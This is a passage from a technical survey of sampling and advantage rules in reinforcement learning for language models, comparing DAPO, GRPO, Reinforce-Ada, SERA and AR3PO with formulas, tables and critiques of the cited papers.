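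Their remedy uses the extra samples only to find a better chosen response. The trainer chooses the highest-scoring of all n responses but rejects the lowest-scoring of five picked at random. With this rule, scores generally rose as n grew from five to 200, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell slightly between 100 and 200. In a separate test with 400 responses, rejecting the response closest to μ − 2σ gave 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the usual rule.

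Xiao and colleagues describe the lowest of five samples as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. Under a normal distribution, however, it is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The rule probably works because the exact position matters little.

That also fits *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which argues that the quality of the chosen response matters most and the choice of rejected response often matters less. It cites experiments in which rejecting a random response worked about as well as rejecting the worst. The choice did matter for Mistral-7B-Instruct, where rejecting a response near μ gave 28.9%, well below the 34.2% for μ − 2σ and the 33.5% for the lowest.

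The usual rule of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one is still used with small samples. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying it to four responses per prompt. With so few responses, the lowest-scoring one is rarely an extreme outlier.

A checker that only labels responses correct or incorrect gives no extreme scores to select by, so the trainer needs another way to choose which correct and incorrect responses to pair. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compared two ways on hard problems, after dropping those with no correct response in eight attempts. Letting the model itself choose the pairs gave an accuracy 5.4 points higher than pairing at random.

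## DAPO: discarding problems whose responses all agree

GRPO learns nothing from unanimous groups, so *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, throws them away and samples other problems in their place. The name stands for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, and *dynamic sampling* is the part that replaces the discarded groups. One training step works as follows:

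1. Draw a batch of problems and sample 16 responses to each.
2. Drop every problem with no correct responses or with 16.
3. Add the remaining groups to a buffer. If it holds fewer than 512 groups, return to the first step with new problems.
4. Compute the advantages within each group, as in GRPO, and update the policy on 512 groups.

The filter counts correct answers instead of comparing rewards. DAPO also penalises very long responses, so the rewards in an all-correct group can differ, but the filter still drops the group.

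DAPO samples 16 responses to a problem and then either keeps the whole group or moves on to another problem. At a pass rate of 0.01, it moves on 85% of the time. Some papers use the name for a different algorithm. Xu and Ding write that DAPO keeps sampling responses to the same problem until it has a success and a failure, and they use their formula for the average number of draws to argue that this is wasteful. At the same pass rate, that procedure would take 100 draws on average. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) describes the filter correctly.

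### Effect on accuracy

DAPO justifies the filter by noting that unanimous groups become more common as the policy improves. In its GRPO training, the share of problems for which all 16 responses were correct kept rising. When Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B on DAPO's English problems with eight responses per problem, the share of responses in unanimous groups similarly rose from roughly 60% to over 80%.

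If the responses all agree on 80% of problems, a batch of 512 problems has only about 102 mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect responses. The average gradient is then five times smaller than if all 512 were mixed, and its noise is about √5, or 2.2, times larger relative to the signal. The smaller size probably matters little, because DAPO's optimiser, AdamW, rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. This rescaling doesn't remove the extra noise, but refilling the batch with mixed groups does.

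DAPO trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and added its changes to GRPO one after another. The scores are average accuracies over 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem:

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| + penalise long responses gradually | 41% |
| + weight all tokens equally | 42% |
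| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling, the last change added, produced the largest gain, at eight points. Because the other changes were already in place, it might have added more or less to plain GRPO. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the comparison gives one score per setting, so we can't tell how much scores would vary across repeated training runs.

Experiments with smaller models found less benefit. Gan, Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on DAPO's problems and averaged their scores on seven mathematics benchmarks in *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026). The 4-billion-parameter model scored 33.7% with GRPO and 34.6% with all of DAPO's changes, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 37.7% and 41.5%. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) tested the filter alone on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 71.2% without the filter and 70.6% with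 it. Nearly all of that small difference came from AIME, so the result shows no gain rather than a clear loss.

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, also found no gain from dynamic sampling. Lian trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and sampled eight responses per problem. Dynamic sampling added more than 25% to the time per step. Accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that the run without dynamic sampling did better.

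Lian's explanation doesn't fit DAPO. Lian assumes the filter can remove all the correct responses to a problem and leave the incorrect ones, so that training then rewards the least bad of them. DAPO never removes individual responses from a group. If a group did lose all its correct responses, DAPO would drop the whole group because the remaining responses would all be incorrect.

The explanation may be wrong even if the measurement is sound. Lian used verl, the training library on which DAPO is built, so the code may well have filtered whole groups. But if it did what the explanation describes, the experiment tested a different algorithm. Lian's comparison on general benchmarks doesn't test the filter, because it includes DAPO only with dynamic sampling turned off. Lian's finding that the filter doesn't help therefore depends only on the Countdown curves for one small model, and *Cost-Aware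 Learning* is better evidence than Lian's paper.

### The cost of a full batch

Trainers usually sample more problems than they need, to avoid a second round of sampling. nano-verl's *Recipe* for DAPO samples 1,536 problems per round to fill a batch of 512, and stops after ten rounds if the batch is still not full. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* uses the same numbers. Ten rounds cover 15,360 problems, about 90% of the 17,000 in DAPO's training set.

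With these settings, the cost rises in jumps:

| Unanimous groups | Mixed groups per round, on average | Rounds to reach 512 | Responses generated per response used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 922 | 1 | 3 |
| 60% | 614 | 1 | 3 |
| 80% | 307 | 2 | 6 |
| 85% | 230 | 3 | 9 |
| 90% | 154 | 4 | 12 |

Reports from training runs are in this range. In *Confucius3-Math*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used DAPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model for Chinese school mathematics and generated up to three to nine times more samples per batch. Many of the discarded samples were in mixed groups that arrived after the batch was full. In the table's first row, 410 of the 922 mixed groups would be discarded this way.

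Wu and colleagues saved these surplus groups for the next batch. The saved responses come from a policy that is one step out of date, but correcting for this made little difference. With the same amount of raw training data, the version that saved surplus groups scored up to three percentage points higher on their evaluation set. It also scored higher after the same number of training steps, which wasting less data can't explain. Wu and colleagues suggest that mixing responses from two similar policies may smooth the updates.

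Plots of accuracy against training steps don't count the responses that were generated and then discarded. Xu and Ding point out that a "step" in such plots is normally a learning step, and that there can be, for example, five times as many sampling steps. *DAPO* reports overtaking an earlier DeepSeek model, trained from the same Qwen base, in half as many training steps. If both had used the same batch size, and DAPO had generated three responses for each one it used, it would still have generated 1.5 times as many responses as the earlier model.

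*DAPO* argues that the extra samples add little to training time. Its trainer has to wait for the longest responses in each round anyway, and spare processors can work on other problems meanwhile. The argument is reasonable for problems sampled in the same round, but a second round can only start after the first has finished.

*QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) trained a model to write hardware designs. The time per step rose noticeably around step 150, when one round of sampling no longer produced enough mixed groups and a second was needed. The project then changed the sampling so that the first round could grow as needed and later rounds would generate only the number of groups still missing. This made training 1.04 times as fast before step 150, 1.44 times as fast after it, and 1.25 times as fast overall.

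A trainer could also avoid sampling hopeless or trivial problems. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts each problem's pass rate before generating responses and keeps the problems with intermediate predictions. The saving depends on how accurate the predictions are, since a wrong one can exclude a problem that would have produced both correct and incorrect responses. Measuring pass rates by sampling avoids that risk, but the measurements become outdated as the policy changes if the trainer repeats them only occasionally.

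### The push away from incorrect responses

With 16 responses per problem, DAPO's filter almost always keeps a problem with a pass rate of 0.5, but keeps one with a pass rate of 0.01 only 15% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* argues that the filter biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. But the bias comes from the fixed group size. The groups that DAPO drops would contribute no gradient under GRPO either, so hard problems have the same share of the total update with or without the filter.

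Gan and colleagues make a different objection, based on a theorem about the average advantage of each kind of response. Take a correct response to a problem with pass rate p. Its group is unanimous only if the other n − 1 responses are correct too, which happens with probability pⁿ⁻¹, and its advantage is then zero. Leaving out these zeros multiplies the average advantage of correct responses by

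α⁺ = 1 / (1 − pⁿ⁻¹).

By the same argument, the average advantage of incorrect responses is multiplied by

α⁻ = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹).

On hard problems, α⁻ is larger than α⁺. At p = 0.05 and n = 8, α⁺ is 1.00 and α⁻ is 1/(1 − 0.698), or 3.3. Gan and colleagues conclude that dynamic sampling teaches the policy to avoid the incorrect responses it has seen rather than to make full use of the rare correct ones.

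The formulas are right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. They describe averages per response, and the filter also changes how many responses of each kind there are. The full calculation for p = 0.05 and n = 8 is:

| | All groups | Mixed groups only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, as a share of the total | 5% | 14.9% |
| Average advantage of a correct response | +2.35 | +2.35 |
| Average advantage of an incorrect response | −0.12 | −0.41 |
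| Combined push towards correct responses | 0.117 | 0.349 |
| Combined push away from incorrect responses | 0.117 | 0.349 |

The last two rows multiply each average advantage by the share of responses it applies to. The two rows are equal within each column because the advantages in every GRPO group sum to zero. The filter triples both, although each response in a mixed group has the same advantage as under GRPO. The average for incorrect responses rises only because it no longer includes the responses with zero advantage.

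DAPO weights all tokens equally, so longer responses count for more, which can upset this balance. If incorrect responses are longer, training pushes the policy away from them more strongly, but this also happens with or without the filter.

The correction that Gan and colleagues propose, called DA3PO, is simple. When fewer than half of a group's responses are correct, it multiplies the advantages of the correct ones by 2. In a group with one correct response out of 16, that response's advantage rises from +3.87 to +7.75, while the other 15 stay at −0.26 each. The average scores on the seven benchmarks were:

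| Multiplier | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DAPO) | 34.6% | 41.5% |
| 1.5 | 39.0% | 44.9% |
| 2 | 39.6% | 46.9% |
| 2.5 | 36.3% | 44.5% |

Every multiplier above 1 improved on DAPO. The policies also kept their variety, since the share of problems solved at least once in 8 or 32 attempts, depending on the benchmark, rose by about six points with both models. Gan and colleagues chose the multiplier using the same seven benchmarks, and they appear to have picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on one of them, AIME 2024. These choices probably inflate the results somewhat, though the gains also appear on the other six benchmarks.

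The theorem is unlikely to explain the gains. With 16 responses, equalising α⁺ and α⁻ requires a multiplier of 1.26 at a pass rate of 0.1 and almost exactly 1 at 0.3. A multiplier of 2 is larger than needed at every pass rate above about 0.045.

The identity for GRPO's update suggests another explanation. For a group with standard deviation σ, ignoring response length, doubling the advantages of the correct responses changes the update from σ × (s̄₊ − s̄₋) to

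σ × (s̄₊ − s̄₋) + σ × s̄₊,

where s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the mean gradients of the correct and incorrect responses. The added term is imitation of correct responses, restricted to problems that the policy usually fails. DA3PO thus combines GRPO with something like DART-Math's extra weight on hard problems. A run with the same multiplier and no filter would show whether dynamic sampling has anything to do with the gain, but Gan and colleagues report none.

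### Learning from unanimous groups

A trainer can also change the advantage so that unanimous groups still contribute to training. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave every correct response an advantage of +1 and every incorrect one −1, regardless of the rest of the group. This rule, which they call the *sign advantage*, needs no extra samples. Xiong and colleagues used the same rule in their Reinforce runs.

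Nie and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K for 200 steps. They compared the sign advantage with a baseline that they call DrGRPO, although it divides by the standard deviation as ordinary GRPO does. The scores are averages over several training runs:

| Responses per problem | Baseline | Sign advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% (7 runs) | 73.8% (7 runs) |
| 8 | 81.7% (7 runs) | 85.8% (5 runs) |

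With eight responses, the worst run with the sign advantage (82.6%) beat the best run with the baseline (82.2%). If the two methods were equally good, five runs would all outscore the other seven only once in 792 times. The size of the average lead is less certain because one run reached 93.6%. Without that run, the lead shrinks from 4.1 points to about two.

It may seem odd that a group with no correct response can teach anything. The explanation is that probabilities sum to one, so probability taken away from incorrect responses has to go somewhere, and on average some of it goes to correct ones. Let ∇p be the gradient of the pass rate. An incorrect response drawn at random has an average log-probability gradient of −∇p/(1 − p), so pushing away from it moves the policy by ∇p/(1 − p) on average. All n responses are incorrect with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Together, the all-incorrect groups therefore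 contribute

(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × ∇p,

which Nie and colleagues show is 1/n times the gradient of pass@n. At p = 0.05 and n = 8 the contribution is 0.70 × ∇p. The expected update from all groups is 2 × ∇p, so 35% of it comes from groups that GRPO ignores.

The expected updates of GRPO and the sign advantage both point along ∇p, but the sign advantage spreads the signal over more groups, which should help most when batches are small. In one baseline run with four responses per problem, 69% of the 800 groups were unanimous. The run used four groups per step, so if the groups were independent, about 23% of its steps had no mixed group. With 512 groups per step, this would practically never happen.

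An intermediate method provides some evidence that the signal from unanimous groups matters in itself. It assigns each response in an all-incorrect group an advantage of −1/n instead of −1. With four responses per problem and a typical pass rate of 0.25, its expected update is smaller than the baseline's, yet it scored 45.9%, compared with 28.4% for the baseline.

However, much of what the policy learned may not have been mathematics. The untrained model scored 25.5% on the main test, which required the answer in a particular format. In a separate test on 200 GSM8K questions, with random sampling and up to 512 tokens per response, it solved 81.4% with one response. On that test, a checkpoint trained with the baseline scored 85.3% and one trained with the sign advantage scored 93.2%. This eight-point lead is far smaller than the 45-point lead in the main test with four responses. During training,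 the limit was only 256 tokens with groups of four. If many responses failed because they exceeded the limit or used the wrong format, making all of them less likely would quickly correct the shared fault. The policy can learn much less from groups that fail for lack of a mathematical idea.

The main risk is noise. The sign advantage is twice the difference between the reward and a fixed reference of 0.5. A reward of 1 or 0 always has a squared distance of 0.25 from 0.5, while its average squared distance from the true pass rate p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at p = 0.05. If the gradients of correct and incorrect responses are equally long, the fixed reference makes the mean square of the update from one response about five times as large at this pass rate, for the same expected update. At p = 0.5 the two mean squares are equal. The choice of reference can matter a lot in practice. When Xu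 and Ding removed their running estimate of each problem's pass rate and relied on rewards normalised over the whole batch, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell sharply.

Nie and colleagues' results vary as this would predict. Among models trained with eight responses, three runs with the sign advantage scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2% on MATH-500, averaging 29.3%, while three runs with the baseline all scored between 32% and 33%. A weaker Qwen model, with 2 billion parameters, gained nothing from the sign advantage on GSM8K. At pass rates near zero, almost all the probability removed from one incorrect response goes to other incorrect responses.

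Errors in the answer key also do more damage with the sign advantage. If the key is wrong and the policy solves the problem correctly every time, the checker marks all eight responses incorrect. GRPO and DAPO ignore such a group, but the sign advantage lowers the probability of all eight correct solutions. In all-correct groups, it raises the probability of solutions the policy already finds, which could reduce the variety of its responses.

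Xiong and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with GRPO ahead of Reinforce, and attributed Reinforce's worse result to all-incorrect groups, which Nie and colleagues consider helpful. The two experiments used different models, problems and training settings, so the value of these groups probably depends on why the responses fail and on how noisy the updates already are. Nie and colleagues did not compare the sign advantage with DAPO, so there is no direct evidence on whether it is better to learn from unanimous groups or to spend extra computation replacing them.

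## Reinforce-Ada: sampling until both kinds have been found

When the responses to a problem are all correct or all incorrect, DAPO moves on to another problem. *Reinforce-Ada* keeps sampling the same one, on the grounds that many such groups result from too few samples. The small base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of training problems with one response, but 81.3% at least once in 256 responses. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, incorrect responses were the ones in short supply. The trained model got every response right on 35.3% of the problems with four responses each, but on only 10.2% with 256.

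An arithmetic error makes the paper's case look weaker than it is. The paper says that the chance of eight responses all being incorrect on a problem with a pass rate of 0.1 (0.9⁸) is about 19%. The correct value is 43%, and 19% is roughly the chance for 16 responses.

Even 16 responses give only a rough estimate of how often a model solves a problem. One of the training sets contains only problems that the untrained model had solved once or twice in 16 attempts. In what must have been a second measurement, 984 of 5,000 such problems (19.7%) had no correct response in 16.

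More sampling can therefore recover many of the missing responses, but some of them are of little use for training. If a policy solves a problem 99% of the time, finding one mistake takes 100 samples on average, and training can raise its pass rate on that problem by at most one percentage point.

### Sampling in rounds

A trainer may need many responses to find a correct one, but only a few to make a useful update. The algorithm therefore separates the number of responses it samples from the number it trains on:

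1. Sample a few responses to every problem in the batch.
2. Retire each problem that has met its quota.
3. Sample another round for the remaining problems, and repeat until all have retired or reached a cap.
4. From each problem's pool of responses, keep a group of n, half correct and half incorrect. If one kind runs short, fill the group with the other.

In the main experiments, n is 4 and the cap is 32 responses per problem. One version of the algorithm stops sampling a problem after the first correct response. The balanced version continues until it has n/2 correct and n/2 incorrect responses, here two of each.

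For example, a hard problem might have a pass rate of 0.05 and be sampled in rounds of four responses. If the first correct response arrives in the third round, the positive-only version stops there, with 12 responses, and trains on one correct and three incorrect ones. The balanced version continues until it finds a second correct response. If that happens in the seventh round, it has sampled 28 responses. It keeps two correct and two incorrect ones and discards the other 24.

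On an easy problem with a pass rate of 0.9, the first four responses will often all be correct. The positive-only version then stops with a unanimous group, while the balanced version looks for mistakes. The averages below follow from the two pass rates:

| Rule | Responses to the hard problem | Hard group mixed | Responses to the easy problem | Easy group mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 responses | 4 | 19% | 4 | 34% |
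| Stop at one correct | 17.4 | 81% | 4.0 | 34% |
| Stop at two of each | 26.4 | 81% | 19.4 | 97% |

For the hard problem, the balanced quota doesn't raise the chance of a mixed group, because both versions continue to the cap if they find no correct response. It makes an even split more likely, though about half the time the policy still fails to produce two correct responses within 32 attempts. For the easy problem, the quota nearly triples the chance of a mixed group but takes almost five times as many samples.

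Training on the whole pool would use every response, but the pool for a hard problem is mostly incorrect responses. *Reinforce-Ada* warns that such pools could dominate the batch and destabilise training.

### What an even split optimises

Forcing an even split also changes what the policy learns to maximise. With s̄₊ and s̄₋ again standing for the mean gradients of correct and incorrect responses, keeping every response in a large group and subtracting the mean reward gives the update

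p(1 − p) × (s̄₊ − s̄₋) = ∇p,

the gradient of the pass rate. In an evenly split group, the mean reward is always 1/2, so each correct response has an advantage of +1/2 and each incorrect one has −1/2. The update becomes

(s̄₊ − s̄₋)/4 = ∇p / (4p(1 − p)).

This is proportional to the gradient of log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of a correct response. Very hard and very easy problems therefore get more weight than they would if the policy were maximising its average pass rate. The group also doesn't show how hard the problem was, because a group with two correct responses out of four looks the same whether it took four draws or 28 to fill.

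The algorithm restores that information by using the mean of the whole pool as the baseline. If the pool's mean is 0.05, each correct response gets +0.95 and each incorrect one gets −0.05. If the mean is 0.9, they get +0.1 and −0.9. The paper's text also describes multiplying the result by 1/p.

That weight comes from a different objective, the average of log p. *RL2ML* (2026) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning weights each problem's ∇p by 1, while the log objective weights it by 1/p. Under the log objective, raising a pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as raising one from 0.4 to 0.8. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the log objective's gradient equals the gradient of pass@k divided by k, summed over all k, so the objective rewards solving a problem at least once in many attempts as well as solving it in one.

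The baseline and the weight don't fully undo the effect of the even split. With an even split and the pool mean as baseline, the average update is

½ × ((1 − p)/p + p/(1 − p)) × ∇p.

The table compares the weight on ∇p under each rule, assuming that the split is exactly even and the pool mean equals p:

| Rule | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log objective | 20 | 2 | 1.1 |
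| Even split, group mean | 5.3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Even split, pool mean | 9.5 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Even split, pool mean, 1/p weight | 191 | 2 | 5.1 |

Using the pool mean alone already gives hard problems a weight of about 1/(2p), because an evenly split group contains far more correct responses than the policy normally produces. Multiplying by 1/p therefore counts the difficulty twice. The 1/p weight would produce the log objective if the group had the same proportions of correct and incorrect responses as the pool. In an evenly split group, advantages of +2(1 − p) for correct responses and −2(1 − p) for incorrect ones would produce it.

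The reported results probably come from a version without the weight. The printed algorithm omits it and sets the advantage to the reward minus the pool mean. The documentation of the code for *Reinforce-Ada* gives the same formula, although it may describe an earlier release. The appendix does include 1/p, but in a derivation that uses all sampled responses in their natural proportions.

There is also a practical reason to leave out the 1/p weight. The researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation because, with one correct response in 512, this would multiply the advantages by 22.6, which could destabilise training. The 1/p weight would multiply them by 512. At the actual cap of 32 responses, with one correct, the factors are 5.7 and 32.

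The pool mean is itself biased, because sampling stops when a correct response appears. For the hard problem with a pass rate of 0.05, the positive-only rule produces pools with an average mean of 0.099, about twice the true rate. If the first round happens to include a correct response, sampling ends and the pool keeps its high mean. Otherwise, the problem gets more draws. The baseline doesn't depend on n, but it is not the unbiased estimate that the paper describes.

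### Accuracy and step time

*Reinforce-Ada* trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 600 steps with 512 problems per step. The scores are averages over four sets of mathematics problems, weighted by the number of problems, with 32 responses to each:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 responses per problem | 45.3% |
| GRPO, 8 responses | 46.1% |
| GRPO, 16 responses | 47.3% |
| DAPO | 45.9% |
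| Stop at one correct | 46.1% |
| Stop at two of each | 47.6% |

The balanced quota scored 2.3 points higher than GRPO with four responses per problem, but only 0.3 higher than GRPO with 16, a lead that a repeat run could easily reverse. A larger fixed group therefore achieves most of the same gain. However, the balanced version saves computation in the update because it updates the policy on only four responses per problem.

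Each step of the balanced version took 290 seconds on eight H100 processors, compared with 102 seconds for GRPO with four responses, so 600 steps take about 48 hours instead of 17. GRPO could complete about 1,700 steps in those 48 hours, but the training curves suggest that it would not catch up by running longer, since the gap in reward persisted until both had levelled off. A comparison with GRPO at 16 responses would favour the balanced version less.

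With the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family, the overhead and the gain were both smaller. A step took 1.59 times as long (375 seconds compared with 236), and accuracy rose from 53.3% to 54.6%. The gains were 1.2 points on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.1 points on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

Waiting for incorrect responses as well as correct ones helped mainly the smallest model, adding 1.5 points over the positive-only quota, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 points for the other three models. It made each step 27% longer for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 13% longer for the 7-billion-parameter model.

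The gains over GRPO were larger when the models trained on the set of hard problems, at 3.6 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.6 for the 7-billion-parameter one. But every method scored lower after training on that set than on the ordinary one. With the smaller model, GRPO fell from 45.3% to 41.9%, while the balanced version fell less, from 47.6% to 45.5%.

The researchers also measured accuracy on 5,000 of the hard training problems, grouped by how often the base model had solved them in 16 attempts. On those it had never solved, GRPO reached 34.1%, DAPO 34.9% and the balanced version 36.7%. Some problems with a pass rate of around 0.1 landed in this group by bad luck, which accounts for part of each method's improvement over the base model's zero. This affects all three methods equally, so it doesn't explain the balanced version's lead of about two points.

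On the easiest problems, DAPO scored 55.8%, below the base model's 61.5%, while the balanced version scored 71.5%. *Reinforce-Ada* suggests that DAPO did badly because it discards problems with high pass rates. But GRPO also gets no gradient from all-correct groups, yet it scored 68.7%. This category contains only 63 problems, so the difference may be noise.

### Why sampling becomes expensive again

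The number of extra samples falls early in training because the policy finds correct responses sooner. It keeps falling with the positive-only quota, but with the balanced quota it starts to rise again after about 300 steps, when incorrect responses to many problems become rare.

The average number of responses needed is symmetrical around a pass rate of 0.5. With rounds of four and a cap of 32, collecting two correct and two incorrect responses takes 26.4 responses on average at a pass rate of 0.05, 6.8 at 0.5, and 26.4 again at 0.95. As a policy improves from 0.05 to 0.95 on a problem, the number therefore falls and then rises again. Simulations in the appendix of *Reinforce-Ada* show this U-shaped curve for caps of 32, 64 and 128.

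The argument for the extra sampling is that incorrect responses keep the policy from settling on a single way of solving each problem. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the balanced version produced the most varied responses at a given level of reward, which agrees with what Xiong and colleagues found about incorrect responses in mixed groups. But accuracy can improve only slightly on a problem with a pass rate of 0.95, and a trainer could replace it with a harder one. Lowering the cap on samples for problems that the policy usually solves would also reduce sampling.

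### Allocating samples by estimated pass rate

A trainer who already has an estimate of each problem's pass rate, p, can decide how many responses to sample in advance instead of waiting for several rounds. *Reinforce-Ada* includes a variant that does this by allocating responses in proportion to 1/√p and multiplying each response's contribution by another 1/√p. Together, the two factors give each problem a weight of 1/p, as the log objective requires.

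Sampling in proportion to 1/p, with no extra weight on the gradient, would produce the same total. In a direct comparison, the two rules reached similar training rewards averaged over problems, but the average over responses eventually fell under 1/p sampling. The researchers concluded that this rule samples hard problems too heavily. The fall is weak evidence of harm, because sampling more responses to hard problems lowers that average even if the policy stays the same. For three problems with pass rates of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9, the average reward is 0.48 under equal sampling, 0.27 under 1/√p sampling, and 0.13 under 1/p sampling.

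The best allocation depends on the objective. Suppose that gradients have similar lengths across problems, so that the variance from one response is proportional to p(1 − p). With n responses, the ordinary objective has a variance of p(1 − p)/n for each problem. For a fixed total number of responses, the sum is smallest when n is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The log objective divides each gradient by p and its variance by p², which changes the best n to √((1 − p)/p). Sharing 48 responses among the same three problems gives:

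| Allocation | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Least variance, ordinary objective | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| In proportion to 1/√p | 31 | 10 | 7 |
| Least variance, log objective | 37 | 8 | 3 |

To keep the log objective, a trainer using the allocation in the last row must multiply each response's reward difference by 1/(np). This factor is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), so it matches GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division would suit the log objective if GRPO sampled more responses for hard problems, but GRPO samples all problems equally.

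Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, keep the ordinary objective. Their method, VIP, predicts pass rates from recent results on the same problem and similar ones, then chooses the allocation with the least predicted variance. It favours problems with a pass rate near 0.5, whereas Reinforce-Ada's variant favours hard problems. Low variance is a questionable goal on its own, because a problem whose groups are always all correct or all incorrect has no variance in its update, but the policy learns nothing from it.

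All these methods depend on good estimates of pass rates, which are hardest to get for hard problems. If a problem has a pass rate of 0.05, four trial responses will all be incorrect 81% of the time. Earlier work by Yao and colleagues estimated pass rates from a separate trial sample and then discarded it. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) keeps the trial responses in the final group and uses their results to decide which problems get the rest of the sampling budget.

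Even with exact pass rates, a small group can't deliver the full 1/p weight. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, analyse an estimator that divides each reward's difference from the group mean by that mean, and skips groups with no correct response. With N responses, the expected update is

(1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)) × ∇p/p.

At a pass rate of 0.05, eight responses give 30% of the intended gradient, so the weight on ∇p is 6 instead of 20. With 32 responses, the weight is about 16. At a pass rate of 0.5, eight responses give 99% of the intended gradient.

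SERA sets each problem's N so that this shrinkage is as equal as possible across the batch. This gives N = 1 + c/(−ln(1 − p)), where c is set so that the values of N add up to the budget. If two problems with pass rates of 0.05 and 0.9 share 32 responses, the hard one gets about 30 and the easy one about two. The hard problem's factor rises from 54% under equal sampling to 77%. But the easy problem's two responses differ only 18% of the time, so SERA also drops problems whose predicted chance of a mixed group is too low.

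If the trainer averaged over all responses, problems with larger groups would also get more weight. Chen and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each response's advantage by the average group size divided by its own group's size. With the same number of training samples as uniform allocation, their method raised coverage with 512 responses by 7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 8 points for Qwen3-4B on BeyondAIME, a set of competition problems. Coverage measures whether a problem is solved at least once in many attempts, which the log objective emphasises, so these results don't imply similar gains with one response.

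### AR3PO: one correct response, or an old one

*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces AR3PO, which samples in stages to generate fewer responses than GRPO. It stops sampling a problem once it has a correct response, and samples at most eight responses per problem. The easiest problems took about four responses on average, which suggests two stages of four.

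If all the responses to a problem are incorrect, AR3PO replaces one of them with a correct response that an earlier version of the policy wrote. GRPO's formula then gives the old response a large positive advantage and each of the seven new ones a small negative advantage. AR3PO has two ways of using these advantages:

- *Advantage-only reuse* trains only on the seven new responses. The old one supplies the contrast that makes their advantages negative, and the policy learns to avoid them.
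- *Policy-recomputed reuse* also trains on the old response, as if the current policy had just written it. This introduces some bias, but avoids the extreme corrections that can result from comparing the current policy with a much older one.

Advantage-only reuse resembles the sign advantage of Nie and colleagues, which also pushes the policy away from responses in all-incorrect groups. AR3PO does so only if the policy has solved the problem before. This excludes problems that have always been too hard for the policy, and most problems with a wrong answer key.

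Zhang and colleagues compared advantage-only reuse with GRPO and DAPO on four mathematics benchmarks. The numbers of responses are for one training step with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Responses per step | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4,096 | 42.2% | 26.5% |
| DAPO | 12,288 | 42.9% | 27.8% |
| AR3PO | about 2,900 | 43.1% | 27.8% |

AR3PO matched DAPO's accuracy with 4.2 times fewer responses on the Qwen model. Generation time fell by a smaller factor, from about 500 seconds per step with DAPO to about 200 with AR3PO, while GRPO took about 250. DAPO's response count includes surplus mixed groups, so the gap would narrow if DAPO sampled only as many problems as it needed.

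Changing how AR3PO reuses old responses affected its score more than the gap between AR3PO and DAPO. When AR3PO corrected for the age of old responses in the standard way, using the probabilities the earlier policy gave them, the Qwen model scored 41.8%, below GRPO. When it recomputed those probabilities with the current policy, the model scored 42.8%. Zhang and colleagues used the second version to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reached 34.0% on AIME 2024 after 130 steps. DAPO had a similar score at that stage but used about nine times as many responses.

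Reusing earlier responses can't help during the first pass through the problems, when few exist. During that pass, which took about 30 steps, the share of problems with no correct response was nearly the same for AR3PO and GRPO. Later, AR3PO reused a response for about 10% of problems, and its share with no correct response fell from about 30% to below 20%, while GRPO's stayed near 30%.

AR3PO does not address groups in which every response is correct. At a pass rate of 0.9, its first four responses are all correct 66% of the time, and it then stops sampling without getting a gradient. The balanced quota would continue sampling to find incorrect responses, which takes more samples.

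## The IsoCompute experiments: responses per problem under a fixed budget

Adaptive methods such as Reinforce-Ada give some problems more samples than others. Many trainers still use the same n for every problem, and they have to choose it together with two other numbers, because

total responses = problems per step × n × training steps.

If the total is fixed, a larger n leaves room for fewer problems per step or fewer steps. The table spends 1,048,576 responses (2²⁰) on a training set of 6,000 problems in three ways:

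| Problems per step | n | Steps | Responses per step | Passes through the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 4,096 | 256 | 22 |
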